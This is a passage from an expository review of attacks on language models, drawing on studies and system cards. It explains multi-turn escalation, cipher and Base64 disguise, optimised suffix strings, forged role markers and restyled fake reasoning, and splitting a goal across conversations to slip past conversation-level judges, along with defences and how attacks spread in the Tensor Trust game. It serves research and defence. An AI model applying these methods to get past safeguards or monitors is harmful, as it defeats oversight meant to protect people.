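Published success rates for escalation can still partly reflect extra tries. A method may score higher only because its program searched through more possibilities, so *MT-JailBench* (2026), another test collection, was designed to separate the parts of a multi-turn attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published multi-turn rates directly because the studies behind them used different forbidden requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

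### The foot in the door

The escalation method that *SoK* tested is called FITD, after the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology. People who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A neighbour who has watered your plants for a weekend may find it hard to refuse to do it for a fortnight. One common explanation is that people judge what they are like partly from what they have done, so the neighbour, having helped once, thinks of himself as helpful and acts accordingly.

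The resemblance to escalation may come from the models' training text. Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns of social influence and negotiation from the human dialogue it contains. If many people in that dialogue gave way after a small concession, a model could reproduce the behaviour without having the motives behind it.

The comparison fails as an explanation because nobody has shown that a language model has a self-image it needs to protect. Models can also respond to concessions they never made. One technique in the taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues supplies invented exchanges in which a model has already complied with harmful requests. A person would know that he had never agreed to those requests, but the model has only the text, which contains a pattern of compliance for it to continue.

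A model's refusal is also easier to undo than a person's. A person who has said no will remember it and may feel bound by it, but an attacker can erase a model's refusal by returning to an earlier point in the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a security test in which an automated attacker learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can rewind to try something else, within a limit of 400 calls to the model.

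The human effect thus predicts fairly well what an attacker might try, but it is little help in finding a remedy. A person can learn that doing one favour doesn't oblige them to do another, whereas a developer has to change how much the earlier text affects the model's next reply.

### Human conversation against automated attack

By 2024, several new defences had brought the success rate of automated attacks close to zero on standard tests, which mostly involved a single message and a single reply. Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested the same kind of defence against people who attacked the model over a conversation. The researchers included Riley Goodside, whose translation example had drawn public attention to prompt injection two years earlier.

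The red teamers were experienced, and most had tested at least three leading models before their release. For each of 240 harmful requests, a red teamer had up to 30 minutes in a chat window. If the attempt succeeded only partially, a second person started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected an apparent success, a third person could try. A language model then checked the successes that the human reviewers had approved.

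Against three of the defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated attacks, which counted a success if any one of the six worked. Against the fourth, a closed commercial system, people succeeded on 70.4 per cent of the requests. Its developers had reported no successful automated attacks, but in a different test. Successful attacks took about 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

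Conversation alone may not explain this gap, because the people and the programs differed in other ways. People could interpret a refusal, up to three of them could try each request independently, and they cost far more. Some of the programs had access to the model's internals, which the people did not. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. About 92 per cent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but some of those may have been a failed first message followed by a better one. Isolating the effect of conversation would require limiting the same people to one message, which the researchers left to future work. The tactic closest to gradual escalation was effective against all four defences, and so were plain direct requests.

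A later comparison by the technology company Cisco used stronger commercial models. On Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 2.19 per cent of the time with single messages and 11.16 per cent with conversations. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74 and 24.68 per cent. On a third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn success was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode turned on. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, and these models now have successors. Still, the gap between the two rates makes a low single-message score weak evidence of how well a model will resist attacks in conversation.

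### Forty-eight students and a small model

The Rome experiment measured success rates for a much wider range of techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to make biased statements, give harmful information and reveal a hidden word. Of the students' 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6 per cent) succeeded. The researchers then labelled each conversation with the techniques it contained.

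| Family of techniques | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made triggers found by computer | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Shaping the conversation's context, including gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
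| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and disguise | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Every family of techniques did better than simply asking, but the ranking is otherwise hard to interpret. Most conversations mixed techniques, so one success can count in several rows, and it's unclear from the table which technique mattered. The categories also overlap in theory. DAN belongs partly under conflicting goals, which has its own row, and partly under fiction, as one would expect if personas work through competing objectives.

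Conversations that used a single technique give a cleaner comparison. Gradual escalation succeeded in 12 of 36 (33 per cent) and DAN in 7 of 22 (32 per cent). The samples are small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 20 to 50 per cent for escalation and 16 to 53 per cent for DAN. These intervals don't account for the same students making many of the attempts, which adds further uncertainty. One task was also far easier than the rest, with a 48 per cent success rate, so a technique could look better because students had used it on that task. The average conversation contained about three attacking messages, which is few for a technique that works gradually.

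Role-play was evidently still the first approach that came to the students' minds. Impersonation and fiction appeared in just over half of all conversations. When students combined role-play with other techniques, they cast the model as another AI in 240 of 331 cases, which is the idea behind DAN.

### What developers found in 2026

Developers now run their own multi-turn tests before releasing a model. Anthropic did this for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, released in September 2026. Its policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

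In the child-safety tests, the model without a system prompt gave harmless replies to 99.9 per cent of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately in only 84 per cent of conversations. The extra chances to fail in a conversation don't fully explain the difference, since ten independent replies, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being harmless, would all be harmless 99 per cent of the time. The conversations may also have been harder in other ways, and they had their own grading rules. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its consumer site, the figure for conversations rose to 100 per cent.

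Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist once the user had presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5. It says these patterns were not pervasive and that the model still declined the most dangerous practical steps. The patterns look like milder versions of the failures that hobbyists exploited in 2022.

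Improvement has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in multi-turn tests on biological weapons but worse in those on surveillance and influence operations. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges.

These results mostly concern the model alone. Anthropic reports that with Fable 5.1's safeguards switched on, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or sensitive questions. Weaknesses in the model's own refusals therefore don't always lead to successful attacks on the product, although an automated attacker may miss weaknesses that a skilled person would find.

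### Who described escalation first

The dates suggest that hackers knew of gradual escalation about a year before academics described it, not several years before, as is sometimes said. Some of the practitioners whom Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 had already succeeded by approaching a forbidden request in small steps. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues still listed the effectiveness of multi-round attacks as an open question. The interview study appeared as a preprint that November. In April 2024, about 15 months after the interviews ended, researchers published Crescendo, which *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes as a series of innocuous requests that build up to harmful content.

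Hobbyists were ahead of only one part of the research world in using gradual escalation. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a collection of red-teaming dialogues in which people attacked a model over several turns. Psychologists had described the foot-in-the-door effect in people decades earlier. Some hobbyists may also have used escalation on older models without leaving a record. Existing records do indicate that practitioners were using the technique while academic tests still consisted largely of single messages.

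### Judging the whole conversation

If an attacker spreads a harmful request over many messages, a safeguard that checks each message separately may not flag any of them. The obvious solution is to assess the whole conversation, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* recommends for jailbreak detectors.

Giarrusso and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. They showed it all the user's messages from 91 successful attacks in the Rome experiment and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It flagged 65.9 per cent of the attacks, and 78 per cent when they also gave it their list of techniques. The test included no innocent conversations, so it didn't measure how often the judge would raise a false alarm.

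False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a judge catches 78 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 78 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,000 innocent conversations. Some of those would involve novelists whose drafts grow darker as the plot develops.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the safeguards to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much legitimate work. It kept its restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology. Those safeguards screened for subject matter rather than escalation, but a system that judges whole conversations would face the same choice between missing attacks and obstructing ordinary users.

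Rereading also takes computing power. If a separate model rereads the entire conversation after each new message, 20 messages of equal length require 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 message readings, compared with 20 if it reads each message once. Engineers can reduce the computation by storing and reusing some of the earlier work.

An attacker can also avoid building up a suspicious conversation. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's security safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the safeguards blocked requests that stated the testers' real objective. In ten sessions, the testers never revealed the goal and divided the work into requests that were harmless or defensive on their own. Four of these sessions produced a working attack on software, each with help from a second, less capable model. In one of the four, the testers spread some of the work over new conversations.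 There was no gradual escalation for a judge to notice, and Anthropic's rules allowed the individual requests.

OpenAI says its safeguards now make better use of context from several conversations, and that it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more cautiously. To do this, a company has to keep records of separate conversations and link them to the same person. If it misjudges a user, that person may get more refusals in conversations unrelated to the one that raised suspicion.

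## Exploiting how models read text

Role-play and gradual escalation would also work on some people, but other jailbreaks involve no persuasion and exploit how a model reads text. The attacker writes a request in code, adds a string of meaningless characters, or inserts a false marker of where one message ends and the next begins. Some models answered questions written in code after refusing them in English, which a person would be unlikely to do.

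### Disguised and encoded requests

An attacker can disguise a request by replacing letters with digits, splitting words, translating the text or putting it into a cipher. Wei and colleagues proposed that these disguises work because of mismatched generalisation, which means that the model can read a form of text that its safety training did not cover. They attributed role-play jailbreaks to a different cause, competing objectives.

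A model learns many languages and notations from the internet text it is first trained on, but safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. Suppose the publisher has trained the detective-novel chatbot to refuse thousands of questions about endings, all in ordinary English. When a reader asks in Morse code who the murderer is, the chatbot may decode the question and answer it, because its safety training never paired Morse code with a refusal.

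Wei and colleagues tested the idea with Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the question and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of their 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38 per cent. When only the question was encoded, the rates were 9 per cent and zero. The researchers infer that refusals depend on what a model has written so far in its reply as well as on the request, so encoding both makes a refusal less likely.

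GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3 per cent, mainly because it couldn't read Base64. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, though the researchers thought a later model might be able to read it. Safety training has to cover every notation a model can read, so a more capable model can be easier to attack in this way.

A model can also read some text that the filter guarding it can't. If the publisher blocks every message containing the word "murderer", a question in Morse code gets past the filter and the chatbot decodes it. A filter built from a small language model has the same weakness if the main model can read ciphers that the small one can't. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

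### Strings of odd characters

Some jailbreaks add a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. The best-known strings come from GCG, a program that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It searches for text that makes a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Most people would struggle to write such a string by hand but can easily paste one into a chat window.

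Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, investigated why the strings work. They used GCG to produce 1,200 strings for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, fitting each to a single harmful request, then tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

The cause lies in the last few tokens before the reply, which label the start of the model's turn. These tokens gather information from the earlier text, and the model begins its reply from them. In some layers, a successful string supplied nearly all of that information and the harmful request almost none. The model can presumably still draw on the request as it writes, since its answer is on topic, but by then it has started to comply.

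Two interventions support this explanation. Blocking the flow of information from the string to those last tokens almost always made the attack fail. Copying the internal activity at those tokens from a successful attack into failed ones made most of them succeed. Strings that dominated the tokens more strongly also worked on more requests. A row of exclamation marks had no comparable effect, so an odd appearance was not enough. But all three models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the mechanism may differ in leading systems.

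### False markers and role confusion

A false marker imitates the labels that divide a conversation into messages. An attacker might place one in a web page, followed by a command, so that the page seems to end and the command seems to come from the user. In theory this fails, because the provider's software breaks up imitation labels.

Prompt injection often works because of what Ye and colleagues call role confusion, in which a text's style misleads a model about who wrote it. They distinguish two ways a model can resist a command hidden in a web page. It can identify the command as coming from a web page, which has no authority to give orders, or it can recognise the command as a type of attack it saw in training. The first method would work however the attacker phrased the command, but they concluded that current models mostly rely on the second, which fails when the attacker finds a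 new phrasing.

To measure role confusion, they needed to find out which speaker a model's internal activity assigns to each token. They took passages of neutral web text and wrapped identical copies in the labels for the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply and material from tools. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a token. Because the wording was the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. For any new token t, it gives a score such as

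reasoning score(t) = P(reasoning label | the model's internal activity at t)

They applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The passages the model had written as private reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning on average. When the researchers deleted every label, they still scored 83 per cent. When the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, the passages scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text.

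The result held for other roles and models. In 200 conversations on each of four open models, text written in the style of a user kept an average user score of 76 to 88 per cent even when it was labelled as tool output. Labels and style evidently affect the same internal feature, and style affects it more strongly.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to identify speakers by role markers rather than by style. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model can easily find the true speaker by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the role named after it. But in training, short instructions nearly always come from users and blocks of data nearly always come from tools, so a model that relies on style gets almost the same answers as one that checks the markers. The difference appears only when someone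 forges a message.

### The restyling experiment

The attack that Ye and colleagues devised for OpenAI's contest exploits a model's reliance on its private reasoning. It adds a forged passage of reasoning, written in the model's own style, that concludes the request is allowed. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models answered 0 to 4 per cent of the requests when these were put plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini answered more than 80 per cent, and the three GPT-5 models answered between 17 and 52 per cent.

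The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries that justified the answer with something absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones. If the models had evaluated the argument as a user's claim, the absurd ones should have succeeded much less often.

The researchers then had another model reword each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. Average attack success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. They also changed one feature of the style at a time on gpt-oss-20b:

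| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns replaced | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five such phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style removed | 20% | 10% |

The main test gives a higher success rate for this model, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute rates. Sentence structure had the largest effect, but replacing a single phrase still cut success by 19 percentage points. This helps explain why practitioners find that small wording changes can make a failed prompt work, and why they struggle to say what made the difference.

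Role confusion, measured before the model had written anything, also predicted which attacks would succeed. Among 626 original and reworded forgeries, the success rate rose from 9 per cent in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90 per cent in the group with the highest. In a separate test, the researchers hid the same command in web pages and varied only the text around it, which sometimes claimed that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the command had the lowest user scores to 70 per cent where it had the highest.

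These results show that style matters, but it is harder to show that style works by confusing the model about roles. Owain Mogford, a professional red teamer, reproduced the main effects on a home graphics card and then tried to change the model's internal reasoning score without altering the text. Attack success barely changed, but it also barely changed when he pushed the model in a direction chosen specifically to affect compliance, so his method may have been too weak to reveal anything. A stronger intervention stopped attacks, but random changes of the same size stopped them equally well. The score also stopped predicting success once he held style constant, which suggests that the score may only correlate with the real cause.

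A co-author of the paper replied that the probe measures role confusion but doesn't necessarily locate the part of the model that produces it. He considered the hidden-command test cleaner evidence because the command never changed. This defence is reasonable, but a claim about who is speaking might also affect compliance in ways other than role confusion. Role confusion is the best available explanation of the restyling result, but Mogford's test of 16 questions on one model neither confirms nor refutes it.

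### Whether leading models are affected

The forged reasoning also worked on models from three other companies, succeeding 92 per cent of the time on GLM-4.6, 84 per cent on Kimi-K2 and 74 per cent on MiniMax-M2. The probes need access to a model's internals, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models, which had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot repeat those measurements on closed systems such as GPT-5.

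Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026, leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. The models seemed to do so by distrusting reasoning that didn't sound like their own, so they were still relying on style. Ye and colleagues consider this distrust a safety problem in itself, because a model that doubts its own reasoning may not act on it, and reading that reasoning then tells people less about why the model behaved as it did.

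Edelman and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a different forgery still worked on leading models. They gave AI assistants everyday tasks involving email, calendars and bank accounts. They then planted a false marker in the data each assistant fetched, followed by another task worded as a user would write it. Both tasks came from the same pool, so the planted one was no more objectionable than the real one. Every model carried out the planted task more than 95 per cent of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5 per cent of the time.

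The researchers also tried malicious tasks, which a model might refuse no matter who asked. Claude Opus 5 carried out almost the same share of these when the user asked (28.6 per cent) as when the request was forged (29.7 per cent). For five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forged requests succeeded between 63 and 96 per cent as often as real ones. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, but a well-built tool might remove suspicious ones. They also didn't test later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

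When Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent a passage, Gemini 3.6 Flash often accepted false markers but was rarely misled by style alone. GPT-5.4 was misled by style more often. An attack that combines both cues can therefore work on models with different weaknesses.

### What a jailbreak costs the model

A wrong answer is of little use to an attacker. A model that has to decode a cipher and follow elaborate instructions while solving a problem may solve it badly. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax.

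In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this tax at Anthropic in May 2026. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Twenty came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from red teamers at the British and American government institutes for AI safety, so most were written by people experienced in attacking real safeguards. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice biology questions from five standard tests. To avoid underestimating an attacker, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score.

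Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning. The cost also depended on the kind of jailbreak:

- Jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play and prompt injection, cost Haiku 4.5 a good deal but generally took less than 10 per cent from the stronger models.
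- Ciphers cost more, and their cost fell more gradually as models improved. Complex ones still took about a third of the score from some strong models.
- GCG strings cost almost nothing on any model.

Much of the difference between models came from how well they could read the ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and successful decoding was strongly correlated with correct answers. Cipher attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation only work if the model can read the cipher, so a weak model is harder to attack this way and its answers are less useful to the attacker. That protection disappears as models improve.

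The jailbreaks lowered performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss was 21.8 per cent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12 per cent on the one that relied mainly on recall. Small losses can also accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 90 per cent of the time completes the whole task 35 per cent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy per step by 7.7 per cent, to about 83 per cent, the model completes the task 16 per cent of the time. In a preliminary test on a task of many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent.

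An attacker therefore has to balance getting past the safeguards against getting a good answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests and Anthropic's current classifiers. Most jailbreaks hardly ever got through. Some complex ciphers got through 52 to 92 per cent of the time but made the models much less accurate. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that a classifier fails to block, which got through 92 to 100 per cent of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5 per cent.

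The researchers advise companies not to count on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when judging whether the model is safe to release. Their evidence comes from one company's models and harmless questions, but it is enough to show that a jailbreak doesn't always seriously damage the answer.

### Defences and their limits

Because of mismatched generalisation, safeguards need to be able to read whatever the model can read. The classifier results suggest this is feasible for many known ciphers, since Anthropic's system blocked most of them. But such a safeguard costs more to run than a simple filter, and developers have to keep extending it as the main model learns to read new forms of text.

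Developers can counter false markers by making the boundary between instructions and data harder to forge. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes Spotlighting, which transforms outside text so that it can't pass for an instruction, and another method that keeps changing the separators so that an attacker can't predict them. *LTBD* (2026) adds boundary markers that a program has learned, without changing the model. Unpredictable separators are hard to copy, but an attacker may not need to copy them if the model identifies instructions by their style.

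Developers can also train a model on examples of forgeries. Edelman and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that both kinds of cue had fooled completely. Training against misleading style worked well on new examples of the same kind but gave little protection against false markers, and training against false markers gave no protection against misleading style. A model can also become too suspicious and obstruct users who want to upload a file because it has learned to distrust every such request. NotInject tests for this problem with harmless messages that contain words typical of injections.

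Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the influence of odd strings on the tokens before the reply, which at least halved attack success with little harm to the model's usefulness. Knowing about this influence also let them make strings that worked on up to five times as many requests.

The provider's software can always identify where each piece of text came from, which allows a more direct remedy for role confusion. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to read the role that a model internally assigns to each token, and raised an alarm when the probes read part of a tool's output as the user's words. The probes separated forged from clean conversations almost perfectly, and did better than detectors trained on actual injections. Asking the model who had written a passage was less reliable, because an attacker could include instructions on how to answer.

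These probes detect only impersonation, so they would miss an injection that doesn't pretend to come from anyone else, or an encoded request from a real user. Even a very accurate detector may not stop people who can keep trying, and Willison has argued that 99 per cent is a failing grade in application security. Other researchers have tried to build the distinction between speakers into the model, for example by attaching a signal for the speaker to every token or by processing each speaker's text in a separate stream. They report better resistance to injections, but according to Edelman and colleagues, they have not tested these designs against forged markers.

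## How a working attack passes from one person to another

Anyone who can read an attack on a language model can copy it. Inie's interviewees adapted what others had posted, and most of the experienced participants in Yu's experiment imitated jailbreaks they already knew. But neither study recorded when people came across an attack, so neither could show why they used some attacks and ignored others. The online game Tensor Trust did keep such a record, and *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses it to follow individual attacks from one player to the next.

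### A bank guarded by a language model

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game that researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley released that year to collect examples of prompt injection. Each player owns a virtual bank account and protects it with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. When someone tries to get in, the game puts what they typed between the two instructions and sends the whole text to a language model. The model is supposed to reply "access granted" only to the code.

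To attack, a player picks another account, usually from a list of about ten with similar balances, and types a message without seeing the defence. The attack succeeds only if the model's entire reply is "access granted", ignoring capitals and surrounding punctuation. The attacker takes 10 per cent of the balance, or 5 per cent if the defence has no closing instruction. The defender earns a small reward if the model gives any other reply.

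Some attacks, called hijacks, get the model to grant access without the code. Others get it to reveal the code, which the attacker then enters. Both are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, since no developer had trained the models to refuse to say "access granted". The code makes the game more like a real application, because without it a player could tell the model to refuse everyone, which a business with customers can't do.

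Players can open their account's attack history. Each entry gives the attacker's name, the time, the result and the money taken, and expands to show the full text of the attack and the model's reply. The designers wanted players to use the history to repair their defences, and expected them to reuse successful attacks too. The game's public news feed lists only names and amounts, so the history is the only place in the game where players can read other people's attacks.

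Copying soon became a nuisance because players at the top of the leaderboard kept using the same attacks on poorly defended accounts. The designers first barred the highest rank from attacking the lowest, but this discouraged the best players from inventing new attacks. They then let the highest rank attack the lowest under restrictions, such as a ban on vowels.

### Waves of attacks

Toyer and colleagues sorted successful attacks into 16 strategies and tracked them over nine weeks. At first, most players just asked the model for the code or told it to grant access. Later, many had the model role-play as a sentient door. Attacks containing a rare token came next. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the game's main model, could not repeat the token and often disregarded the defender's instructions when an attack included it. The designers attribute these waves to the attack history. A strategy spread until most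 active players had a defence against it, and then another replaced it.

Players also took apart the attacks that had beaten them and added the useful pieces to their own. Some material came from outside the game. Someone had already listed the rare token online, and the trick of repeating one character many times had appeared on Twitter. According to the designers' announcement of the game, players had brought in versions of DAN within a few weeks.

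When a wave of players starts using the same strategy, outside sources make it hard to tell how they learned it. A hundred players might each have received the strategy in an attack, or they might all have read the same post. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to know which attacks each player received.

### Matching received texts with others in circulation

The first version of the Tensor Trust paper covered 126,808 attacks. By the time Toyer and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2024, the collection had grown to more than 563,000. Players had agreed to publication when they created their accounts. Chen and colleagues analysed all 563,349 attack records, which date from 17 June 2023 to 17 February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and the rest were tests on a player's own defence or in a practice area. The 3,244 people who attacked other players succeeded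 in 7.9 per cent of their attempts.

Chen and colleagues compared different texts for the same player at the same time, because counting how often people used attacks they had received would be misleading. Someone who plays all day receives and sends many attacks, so some texts would be both received and sent even if the player never opened the history.

Suppose a player called Mara receives an attack on Tuesday afternoon. For comparison, the researchers choose up to five other texts that players sent in the previous 24 hours to accounts with the same model as hers and a similar balance. They choose only texts that Mara doesn't receive in the next fortnight. They then check which of the texts, including the one she received, she uses against another player within a week. Her enthusiasm for attacking can't explain a difference between the text she received and the others, because it is the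 same for all of them.

They made this comparison for 245,829 received attacks and about 1.2 million matched texts. They counted only the first time a player received a given text, and left out texts that were very short, contained the player's own access code, or were ones the player was already using. They treated texts that differed only in capitals or spacing as the same.

Some texts are also more attractive than others, whoever receives them. The researchers therefore estimated an equation of this form:

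U = β × received + γ × log(1 + popularity) + E + T

U is 1 if the player used the text within a week and 0 if not. "Received" is 1 for the text that arrived and 0 for the matched ones, and popularity is the number of players who used the text in the previous 24 hours. E accounts for everything about the player and the moment, and T accounts for everything constant about the text. β is the remaining difference in the chance of use between receiving a text and not receiving it. The researchers also ran versions without T, without popularity and without either, to check whether the result depended on including them.

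### Copying what worked

Players rarely used the matched texts, but they often used attacks that had beaten them.

| What happened when the text arrived | Cases | Used against others within a week |
|---|---|---|
| It broke the player's defence | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| It failed but revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| It failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| It never arrived (matched texts) | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

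A text that had broken a player's defence was 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points more likely than a matched text to appear in that player's later attacks, across all four versions of the equation. Of the reuse seen over two weeks, 81 per cent happened on the first day.

Failed attacks still account for many of the copies because so many attacks failed. The percentages in the table imply about 1,550 reuses of failed texts and 1,380 of successful ones. But receiving a failed text doesn't seem to have encouraged players to use it. After the researchers accounted for popularity and for the text itself, players were slightly less likely to use a failed text they had received than one they had not.

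A near-miss is an attack that the game scores as a failure because the model replied "access granted" but then kept talking. These replies look like successes, and a research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 104 of them and judged that 69 per cent granted access and another 29 per cent partly did. Players still copied near-misses about as rarely as plain failures. In many cases the same attacker got in within the hour using a different text, and players then copied the successful text 18 per cent of the time and the near-miss 1.4 per cent.

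Chen and colleagues conclude that players followed the score rather than the look of the reply. This is understandable, since the attack history stated whether each attack had succeeded and how much money it took. A person reading a screenshot of a jailbreak on a forum doesn't have that information and may be swayed more by how the reply looks.

Attacks that revealed the access code fit the same pattern. The game scored them as failures, but in 68 per cent of cases the attacker used the code within an hour to take the money. Players copied 9.5 per cent of the attacks that led to such a theft and 3.0 per cent of the rest.

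Near-misses did influence players somewhat. After receiving one, players were 2.2 percentage points more likely to use a different but closely related text than after receiving a plain failure. The increase after a success was about the same (2.6 points). Players who received a near-miss seem to have taken the idea and looked for better wording.

### Payoff-biased social learning

Researchers who study how behaviour spreads distinguish several rules for deciding what to copy. A conformist copies what is common. A learner with a prestige bias copies people whom others copy. In payoff-biased social learning, people copy behaviour they have seen bring good results. This last rule requires information about results, which is often hard to get. A farmer can see what a neighbour plants but may have to wait for the harvest to learn whether the crop was a good choice.

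In Tensor Trust, a player who had just lost a tenth of their balance to an attack knew immediately that it worked against at least one defence, and had an exact copy of it. As payoff-biased learning predicts, players copied successful attacks far more than failed ones and ignored near-misses, which earned nothing.

Conformity explains the players' behaviour less well. They were less likely to reuse a text they received when more players had recently used it, whereas conformists should have been more likely to. This isn't a clean test, because defences against a popular attack may already have improved. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* (2017) also reports strong evidence of payoff bias and none of conformity, among wild capuchin monkeys learning new ways to process food. In an online quiz reported in *The emergence and adaptive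 use of prestige* (2020), people relied on prestige when they couldn't see directly who was succeeding. This suggests that fame may matter more among hobbyists on social media, who see few failures, than it did in the game.

Revenge is another possible explanation for the copying, but only 33 per cent of the reuse included an attack on the player who had sent the text. Players may also have learned the attacks from friends, perhaps in the same chat group as the attacker. If so, they should also have picked up the attacker's other texts, including those they never received. They used the texts they had never received no more often than the matched texts. Chen and colleagues can't rule out that a friend passed on just the one attack, or tell whether losing money mattered in itself or only as proof that the attack worked.

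Copying successes can limit new ideas if everyone does it. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a computer simulation of scientists learning from one another, found that copying whatever currently succeeds reduces the variety of ideas and may prevent later breakthroughs. The simulation concerned science rather than attacks, but the experienced participants in Yu's experiment narrowed their ideas in a similar way. Copying had not replaced invention in Tensor Trust, where almost three-quarters of the attacks that Chen and colleagues traced used a text that nobody had submitted before.

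### Who did the copying

Tensor Trust players hardly ever took their first attack from the history of attacks against them. Only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first one, and only six used a received text for it. After 61 per cent of received attacks, the player attacked nobody in the following week, and this share was almost the same whether or not the received attack had succeeded.

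The more attacks players had made in the previous week, the more they favored successful attacks over failed ones when copying. Among players who had made no attacks that week, a success was only 0.4 percentage points more likely to be copied than a failure. The difference was 4.5 points for those who had made one to nine attacks and 17.4 points for those who had made 50 or more. Long experience added little once the researchers accounted for recent activity. Being beaten affected which texts players used, but not whether they attacked.

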